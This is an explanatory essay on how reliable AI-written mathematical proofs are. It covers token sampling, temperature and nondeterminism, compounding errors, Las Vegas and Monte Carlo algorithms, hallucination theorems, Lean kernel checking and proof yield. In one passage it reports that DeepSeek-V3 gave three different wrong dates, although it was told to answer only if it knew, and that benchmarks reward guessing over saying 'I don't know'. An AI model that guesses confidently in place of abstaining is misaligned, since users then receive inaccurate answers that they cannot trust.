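# Can AI-Written Mathematical Proofs Be Made Certain, or Only Probably Correct?

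## What it means for an AI-written proof to be reliable

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement follows from assumptions and results that mathematicians already accept. Until recently people wrote nearly all proofs, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) traces AI's progress from school arithmetic to research. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with proofs written in ordinary language. An AI agent called Rethlas has since settled a question in commutative algebra that a mathematician posed in 2014.

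A language model writes a proof as it writes any other text, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. When asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.5 for "Let", 0.3 for "Suppose" and almost 0 for unrelated words. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, repeats until the program draws a marker that ends the answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens. A proof of several pages takes thousands of draws.

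When a language model generates text, nothing tests whether a sentence is true. Training makes text that tends to be correct more probable. This works well on familiar material but less well elsewhere, where Ju and Dong describe a divide between "plausible text and rigorous truth". In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that the chatbots she tried were usually right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of her field. Every model she asked assumed that a piece of theory about ordinary categories carries over to certain infinite-dimensional ones, which specialists know to be false.

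### One theorem, in words and in Lean

An informal proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical language, for human readers. Here is one for the theorem that the sum of two even natural numbers is even:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = s + s and b = t + t for some natural numbers s and t. Hence a + b = (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t), so a + b is even.

The reader fills in whatever the text leaves out, here the fact that the order of addition does not matter. This is harmless in a three-line proof, but the gaps in a hundred-page proof can hide errors that experts miss. Ju and Dong describe two cases from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. A 1994 paper gave a negative answer to the Busemann–Petty problem, a question about the volumes of convex bodies, in every dimension from four up, but a 1999 paper proved that the answer is positive in dimension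 four. Another paper, published in 2004, was not retracted until 2023, although a counterexample to its main result appeared in 2006.

A formal proof is a proof in a fully specified logical language, so that a program can check every step. The software in which people write and check such proofs is a proof assistant; Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. In Lean the theorem about even numbers can look like this, along the lines of the version in ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024), a tutorial from a Berlin research institute:

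```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. In it, a and b are natural numbers, `ha` is the assumption that a is even, `hb` is the assumption that b is even, and the claim is that a + b is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines "n is even" to mean that n = r + r for some r. The two `obtain` lines therefore unpack the assumptions into numbers s and t and the equations a = s + s and b = t + t. The line `use s + t` supplies s + t as the r for a + b, which leaves a + b = (s + t) + (s + t) to prove. The `rw` line substitutes s + s for a and t + t for b, and `ring` proves the resulting equation by the ordinary laws of arithmetic.

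Suppose a writer proving that the sum of two even numbers is even uses the same letter for both, with a = s + s and b = s + s. Then a + b = 4s, which is even. The conclusion is true, but the argument covers only the case where a and b are equal, which a hurried reader may well miss. In Lean the same slip produces an error, because the assumption that b is even gives only some number whose double is b, and nothing shows that this number equals s.

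Commands such as `ring` tell Lean how to build the complete formal proof, which is much more detailed than the commands. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects that proof. The university notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explain that if the kernel is correct, bugs elsewhere in the system cannot let a false theorem through. Authors also rarely start from nothing, since a proof may cite any theorem in Mathlib, which held about 283,000 in 2026.

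Two properties describe any checker of proofs, whether program or person. A checker is sound if it accepts no proof of a statement that does not follow from its axioms, the basic assumptions it takes as given. It is complete if it accepts every correct proof that someone puts to it. A checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and of no use to anybody. Proof assistants aim at soundness and give up a good deal of completeness for it: Lean rejects the three-line proof in words above, correct as it is, because the text is not in Lean's language. (Logicians also call a formal system complete if it can settle every statement in its language. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic can do so. That is a limit on what has a proof at all, and it casts no doubt on the proofs that a sound checker accepts.)

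### Three meanings of "reliable"

The question of whether AI-written proofs are reliable can mean three different things, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

One sense of reliability is repeatability, meaning that the same input gives the same output every time. Ordinary sampling usually isn't repeatable because each run makes new random draws, but engineers can make it so by fixing the random choices and the arithmetic. Cryptography can also certify how an output was produced. *Sable* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier recomputes the random values behind each draw and checks a cryptographic argument that a particular model, with particular weights, produced a particular text. Such a certificate establishes where the text came from, but it would be equally valid if the text contained a false proof, such as a proof that 1 = 2.

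A model does not have to produce the same proof each time for its proofs to be correct. The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* gives two short proofs that any multiple of an even number is even. One names the required number explicitly and finishes by algebra, while the other uses only an automatic simplifier. A model that wrote one proof on its first attempt and the other on its second would score badly on repeatability, even though both proofs are correct.

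Yield is the chance that a procedure produces an accepted proof within a given budget of time or attempts. It depends on the problem as much as on the model. Ju and Dong cite results in which DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, proved 71% of the problems in a graduate-level algebra set and 33% in a set at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. They also report that Aletheia, a research agent that Google built on Gemini Deep Think, solved six of the ten research problems in the First Proof test. A low yield means more expense and more waiting, but it doesn't mislead anyone as long as the failures can be recognized.

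That proviso raises the remaining question of how often a check passes a proof that does not establish the claim, which is called false acceptance. Human referees falsely accepted the 1994 paper on the Busemann–Petty problem. This meaning of reliability matters most to anyone who wants to build on a theorem, because a false acceptance looks exactly like a success. The rate of false acceptance can also rise while yield appears to improve, because a laxer judge accepts more proofs and some of the extra ones are wrong.

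### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo algorithms

A procedure can make random choices without making its result doubtful. Computer scientists have studied such procedures, called randomized algorithms, since the 1970s, and they classify them by whether the randomness can lead to a wrong answer or only to no answer. Babai (1979), in *Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing*, proposed the name "Las Vegas algorithm" for a procedure whose result can always be checked. It returns either the correct answer or, with probability below one half, a question mark. The probability that ten independent runs all return a question mark is therefore below 1 in 1,000. A Monte Carlo algorithm always returns an answer, but the probability that the answer is wrong has a known upper limit, which Babai set at one third.

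Motwani and Raghavan (1995), in *Randomized Algorithms*, define a Las Vegas algorithm slightly differently, as one that always gives the right answer and varies randomly only in its running time. (Stopping a slow run early and printing a question mark gives Babai's version.) Motwani and Raghavan's example is randomized quicksort. To sort the list 3, 1, 2, the algorithm picks one number at random, compares the others with it, puts the smaller ones to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. If it picks 2, two comparisons are enough. If it picks 1 or 3, the other two numbers land on the same side and need a third comparison. The average is 8/3 comparisons, and the output is always 1, 2, 3.

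For longer lists the spread is wider. The algorithm compares the ith and jth smallest numbers only if it picks one of them before any number that lies between them, which happens with probability 2/(j − i + 1). Motwani and Raghavan add this up over all pairs to show that sorting n numbers takes at most 2n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) comparisons on average. For 100 numbers that limit is about 1,037. The unluckiest run takes 4,950 comparisons, but like every other run it sorts the list correctly.

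The Miller–Rabin primality test is a Monte Carlo algorithm that decides whether a large number is prime without looking for its factors. Take 91, which is 7 × 13. The test picks a random number b from 1 to 90 and computes the remainder of b⁴⁵ on division by 91 (the exponent is half of 90). If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. For b = 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is certainly composite. For b = 10 it is 90, and the test wrongly passes 91 as prime. Eighteen of the ninety choices of b produce this error, so the test errs on 91 with probability 1/5 in a single round and 1/25 in two independent rounds.

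Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, proved that at most a quarter of the choices of b let any composite number above 4 pass the test, even one that is hard to detect. After k rounds the probability of error is therefore below 1/4ᵏ. Thirty rounds bring it below one in a billion billion, which Rabin thought small compared with the rate at which computers themselves make errors. Passing the test does not prove that a number is prime. Rabin took the bound to describe how rarely the procedure errs over many uses, not the probability that a particular number is prime, because a number is either prime or not.

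### Which kind an AI prover resembles

A language model that drafts formal proofs until a sound checker accepts one resembles a Las Vegas algorithm, because the drafts are random and many are wrong, but the checker rejects every wrong one. An exercise in Motwani and Raghavan is to show that if one attempt takes time T, checking it takes time t, and an attempt is correct with probability γ, then repeating until the check succeeds takes (T + t)/γ on average. With nine minutes for a draft, one minute for the check and one good draft in twenty, the user waits 200 minutes on average. However, Babai's definition requires an answer at least half the time, and nobody can guarantee that for a hard theorem. If the model has no chance of finding a proof, γ is zero and the loop never ends.

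If a person or another model checks informal proofs, a wrong proof can get through because either judge can make mistakes. Such a judge comes with no bound on its error, so the method does not meet the definition of Monte Carlo, and we cannot assume that enough repetition will shrink the error. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one language model defend an answer and another challenge it, and states that this arrangement has no formal soundness or completeness. The defending model may argue well for something false, and the challenging model may miss the flaw. The method instead offers a measured accuracy on test questions. Repetition also helps less than it does in testing primes, because models that share a misconception, as Riehl's did about categories, can approve the same bad step every time, whereas each round of Miller–Rabin draws a new b independently.

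A judge's error can be bounded under strong assumptions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a finite collection of candidate verifiers that is known to contain a perfect one. The learning procedure discards every candidate that disagrees with a set of labelled examples, then accepts a new argument only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so the procedure never accepts a faulty argument. It may reject good ones, and the number of examples needed to make that rare grows in proportion to the size of the collection. Nobody has such a collection for a language model acting as judge, and one broad enough to be sure of containing a perfect verifier would probably be far too large for the bound to be useful.

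A person who wants a proof from a language model starts by sampling drafts, which may contain errors. If the drafts are formal, a proof assistant checks them until one passes or the budget runs out. The user must then check that the acceptance is genuine, which depends on the kernel, the axioms and the machine. The user must also check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. If the proof exists only in words, the user must choose among drafts with the help of judges who can err, and needs to know how often they do. Only after these steps can the user decide how much certainty to claim for the theorem.

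## How sampling produces errors, and why fixing the output does not remove them

A draft proof is a long run of random draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those draws. For a draft with the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ,

> P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given" and every factor also depends on the user's question. Each draw therefore depends on everything the model has already written, mistakes included. If "Let" has probability 0.5 as the opening token and "a" has probability 0.4 after "Let", then a fifth of all drafts open with "Let a".

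### Scores, temperature and truncation

The network itself produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a score can be any number. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

> probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

T is the temperature. Suppose the correct next symbol in a proof is ≤, and the network scores ≤ at 2, < at 1 and = at 0, with every other token scoring too low to matter.

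| Setting | ≤ (correct) | < | = |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score. Top-p truncation removes unlikely tokens. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and scales their probabilities up to sum to 1. Here ≤ and < together reach 0.910, so the program drops =.

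At temperature 1, a third of the drafts go wrong at this symbol. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at any positive temperature, so every false proof has some chance of appearing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that any such model must sometimes hallucinate, or produce a plausible falsehood. This argument does not show how large that chance is, and it could be one in a billion billion. Truncation can make some false proofs impossible, but it also excludes some correct ones. If the correct symbol had been =, neither top-p at 0.9 nor temperature zero could have produced it.

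Sampling at temperature zero can miss the most probable text because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose a proof can open in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after the first opening and 0.9 after the second. Temperature zero selects the first opening and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the second opening leads to one with probability 0.36.

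### Whether small errors compound

One false step can ruin a proof, and a long proof offers many chances to take one. If each step is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, then all the steps of a 1,000-step proof are right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023, on a lecture slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes each token on the basis of the ones before it.)

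*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model can complete about ln s / ln p steps with overall probability s. For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and 6,931 at p = 0.9999, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a proof about ten times as long. To get a 1,000-step proof right 99% of the time, a model would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

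The calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

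To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more often the same models got turn 100 wrong. This is probably because pretraining teaches models to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. The effect vanished in "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before each answer. The thinking versions of Qwen3 did as well at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one.

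*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how earlier errors make later ones more likely. The error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate after a correct history and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise it. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.002, the rate at step 1,000 is about 0.007. The formula is a qualitative sketch, and the paper does not estimate q or c from data.

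When the total number of errors is fixed, clustering leaves more proofs correct, because one false step already makes a proof wrong and further errors in it make no difference. Suppose that 1,000 proofs, each 1,000 steps long, contain a total of 1,000 errors. If the errors fall independently, about 370 proofs contain none. If they come in clusters of five, there are only 200 clusters, and about 820 proofs contain no errors. In the formula above, c doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run because it matters only once an error has occurred.

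Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to treating all tokens alike. They suppose that only k of the n tokens in a text carry real decisions, and write

> P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

with a much lower error rate e_non for the rest. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 can go wrong, each with probability 0.001, the chance of a correct text is 0.91 instead of 0.37. Arbuzov and colleagues call their account "a synthesis, not a derivation", and it is not clear that it carries over to mathematics. A clumsy synonym leaves an essay intact, but a wrong sign can ruin a proof even where it depends on nothing far away. They also suggest that k may stop growing as texts get longer, which is hard to believe of a proof in which every new lemma brings new decisions.

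The weakest assumption is that mistakes go unrepaired. A thinking model can try an approach, find a small case that contradicts it and start again, and the final proof may not show the failed attempt. If a model repairs nine in ten of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the 1,000-step proof is right with probability 0.90.

Repair is harder in long work, however, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding where. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the step where a failed run first went wrong. Their accuracy fell from 63.2% on short science tasks to at most 26.8% on long software tasks. One remedy is to split the work into short pieces. *LEAD* (2026) reports that long runs become more reliable when the model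 handles each step in isolation, and that merely shortening the text it has to read does not have the same effect. Mathematicians do something similar when they divide a proof into lemmas.

### The record on long tasks

Accuracy per step has risen quickly. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could carry out in one go and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the steps were independent, the error rates would be about one in 540, one in 1,900 and one in 9,800 steps. All three models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

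Results are less tidy for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the mean success rate of ten models was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. With a constant error rate, success would have fallen less steeply at first and kept falling. The paper attributes the pattern to agents persisting in their errors. That may be part of the explanation, but the longer tasks also seem to have been harder from the start. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of the short tasks and 25% of the very long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives better evidence of decline within a run. Across long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

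The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in early 2025, METR found that leading models almost always completed tasks of under four minutes and rarely completed tasks of over four hours. It also reports that METR credited the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors. GPT-5 later reached a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

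*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

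METR's data are also evidence against errors being independent between runs. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were a fair coin toss, only one task in 64 would show six successes. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from which problem the user brings, and sampling another answer does little to reduce it.

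Difficulty also does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

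A 50% success rate is a low standard for a proof. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. By the compounding formula, a model that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. This is a rough estimate at best, because the formula's assumptions hold up poorly.

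### Why temperature zero is often not repeatable

Random draws can cause errors. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws in theory, because the program then always takes the token with the highest score. In practice, the same model often still gives different answers to the same question.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, a computer evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number. A language model's scores come from very long sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digits can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may then change too.

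Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this variation comes mainly from changes in how many other people are using the server. The server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, reasoning that processors finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

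To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

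The lab then rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but the change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the method in the same month. A different processor or software version may still give a different text.

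### The same wrong proof every time

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true before the fix, because Queens is part of New York City. Fixing the output did not affect their accuracy, and it does not correct false statements either. Suppose that in the earlier choice between ≤, < and =, the network gives its highest score to <, which is wrong, and its second-highest to ≤, which is right. At temperature 1, about a quarter of the drafts contain the right symbol, but at temperature zero with repeatable arithmetic, every draft contains the wrong one.

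Repeatability can also hide signs of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. A user who saw all three would know not to trust any of them, but a perfectly repeatable system would have given the same wrong date each time.

Variation is also useful to anyone who can recognize a correct proof. If 30% of independent drafts are correct, ten drafts include at least one correct proof with probability 0.97, whereas ten copies of the same draft are no more likely to include one than a single copy.

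### Theorems on unavoidable errors

Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on how far better training can remove errors from base models. These models have only been through pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict a large body of text. The proof compares writing valid text with telling valid text from invalid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For the classification task, flip a coin to pick either a text from the training data, which the theorem takes to be entirely valid, or a random member of E. A base model can serve as the classifier: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Then

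> error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and those texts' share of the training data.

Because of the coin flip, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of E that the classifier accepts plus the share of the training data that it rejects. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the accepted share of E is at most the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The rejected share of the training data is at most δ more than the probability that the model writes a rejected text. Rejected texts are either errors or valid texts, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Accepted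 and rejected errors together make up the model's error rate, so twice the misclassification rate is at most that error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ, which is the inequality. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, errors outnumber valid texts by 100 to 1 and δ is 0.01, then at least 18% of what the model writes is wrong.

The limit is most severe for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Proofs are different, because validity follows from rules. A program can sort valid formal proofs from invalid ones without error, so the misclassification rate can be zero, and the inequality then does not rule out a model that writes only valid formal proofs. However, it does not show how to train one.

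Kalai and colleagues' argument does not rely on models writing one token at a time, so it would apply to any base model that fits the distribution of its training text. Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, instead traces mathematical errors to the design of language models, which she calls "fundamentally statistical, not logical, engines". That is a fair warning against trusting a proof just because it is fluent.

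The result depends on δ being small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training can change this, and a model that abstains can avoid errors entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a table of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

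Models seldom abstain in this way, partly because tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

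Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion by a different route. They treat a model as a computable function that gives one fixed answer to every question, so their theorem covers perfectly repeatable models as well. List all the models in some computable family, list all the questions, and construct a truth that contradicts model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal:

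| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **7** | 2 | 5 |
| Model 1 | 7 | **4** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| Constructed truth | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. More training only produces another model that is already on the list.

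The truth in this argument is constructed to defeat the models, and it need not resemble anything people ask about. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single truth defeats all language models at once, and describes it as a worst case. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still err very rarely. If users ask question n with probability 1/2ⁿ and a model is wrong on every question after the thirtieth, it errs about once in a billion questions.

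Xu and colleagues also give examples closer to mathematics, such as deciding which statements about the addition and order of natural numbers are provable. The time this takes grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A model whose running time grows only polynomially must therefore get some statements wrong, unless it declines to answer them.

Neither theorem implies that proofs accepted by a sound checker contain errors, because both concern what the model writes before any check. Even if 99% of the drafts are wrong, the checker rejects all the wrong ones, and the user gets either a valid proof or none. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to models that get help from external tools. The diagonal argument does apply to a model and a checker together, since they form a larger computable system. But that system can fail by returning no proof, however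 long it searches, so the argument limits how often it returns one.

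## Generating proofs until a proof assistant accepts one

A user who wants a formal proof can have a language model keep drafting until the proof assistant accepts a draft or the budget runs out. How well this works depends on what the proof assistant checks and how often drafts pass.

### What the kernel does

Lean tactics, such as `rw` and `ring`, are programs that build parts of a proof term, a single expression that records the complete proof. The kernel checks each part of the finished term against the rules of Lean's logic, regardless of which tactics built it.

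In that logic, a statement works like a data type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then the expression `h p` is a proof of Q. When the kernel reaches `h p`, it checks that h is a function and that p proves exactly the statement h takes as input. If p proves anything else, the kernel rejects the whole term.

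Suppose a model has to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two equations, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The model tries this:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` proves an equation when both sides come out the same after computation. It would prove n + 0 = n at once, but here it fails. Lean's error message shows that the left side, 0 + n, is not equal to n by definition. The computation is stuck because both equations for addition look at the second number, and Lean does not know whether n is 0 or one more than some other number. The obvious repair is to treat those two cases separately, by induction:

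```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

In the `succ` case, `ih` is the assumption that 0 + k = k, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds 1 to both sides of it. From these lines the tactics build a term that is roughly `Nat.rec rfl (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n`, and the kernel checks it piece by piece:

1. Here `rfl` has to prove 0 + 0 = 0. The equation a + 0 = a turns the left side into 0, so the two sides agree.
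2. If `ih` proves 0 + k = k, then `congrArg Nat.succ ih` proves (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. The induction needs a proof of 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The equation a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, so these are the same statement.
3. `Nat.rec` is the rule of induction. It takes a proof for 0 and a function from proofs for k to proofs for k + 1, and gives a proof for any n. Both inputs fit, so the term proves 0 + n = n. That is the statement in the file, and the kernel accepts.

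The failed draft never reached the kernel, because `rfl` found the mismatch and built no term. If a faulty tactic had built one, the kernel would itself have compared 0 + n with n and rejected the term.

Proof terms can be enormous, and Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. Some proof assistants do without them by using an older design he describes, known as LCF after a system that Robin Milner built in the 1970s. In an LCF-style system such as Isabelle, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions, one for each rule of inference, can create a value of that type. To derive Q, a program passes the theorems "if P then Q" and "P" to a kernel function, which returns the theorem "Q". The system checks each step as it happens and need not store anything afterwards.

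A stored term does let a stranger check the proof later with different software, a use that Paulson's comparison plays down. Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it with the official kernel and, on request, with four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under either design, a tactic or a language model can propose anything, but only the kernel's rules can produce a theorem.

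### A fixed verdict on a random draft

Given the same file, Lean version and library, the kernel always gives the same result. If the kernel is sound, it rejects every invalid proof, however many drafts the model samples and at whatever temperature. The randomness of sampling affects which proof the user gets and how long it takes.

This guarantee holds only if the kernel has no bugs and the file has no hidden assumptions. A loop that makes 5,000 attempts is more likely than a single attempt to hit on a flaw in the checker, if there is one.

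An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the community's check of it proved repeatable. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code on their own machines and got the same export file.

Time and memory are the exception. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

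Step limits can have the same effect. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checkers on the Riemann proof and reported the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of them, lean4lean, passed 175,182 of the 175,187 files with its default settings. It reached its step limit on the other five and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Two other checkers, in the versions that came with Lean at the time, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of one of them supported it and accepted the proof. In all these cases the user risked losing a valid proof, which would reduce the yield, but none of them could have let an invalid proof through.

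### How yield grows with the number of attempts

Let p be the probability that a single draft passes. The draft fails with probability 1 − p, and if the drafts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

> yield = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose only one draft in a thousand is correct, so p = 0.001. Then 693 attempts give an even chance of at least one correct proof, 1,000 give 63%, and 5,000 give 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The model can therefore still be a dependable source of proofs if each attempt takes little time and computing power.

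Suppose each attempt independently has probability p of producing a proof that the proof assistant accepts. If p is one in a billion, 5,000 attempts yield a proof with probability 0.000005, so repeated failure does not distinguish this case from p = 0, where no number of attempts would succeed. After 5,000 failures, a user can be fairly confident that p is below about 0.0006, because a larger p would produce that many failures in a row less than 5% of the time. But p could still be 0.0001, in which case another 20,000 attempts would probably succeed, or the statement could be false.

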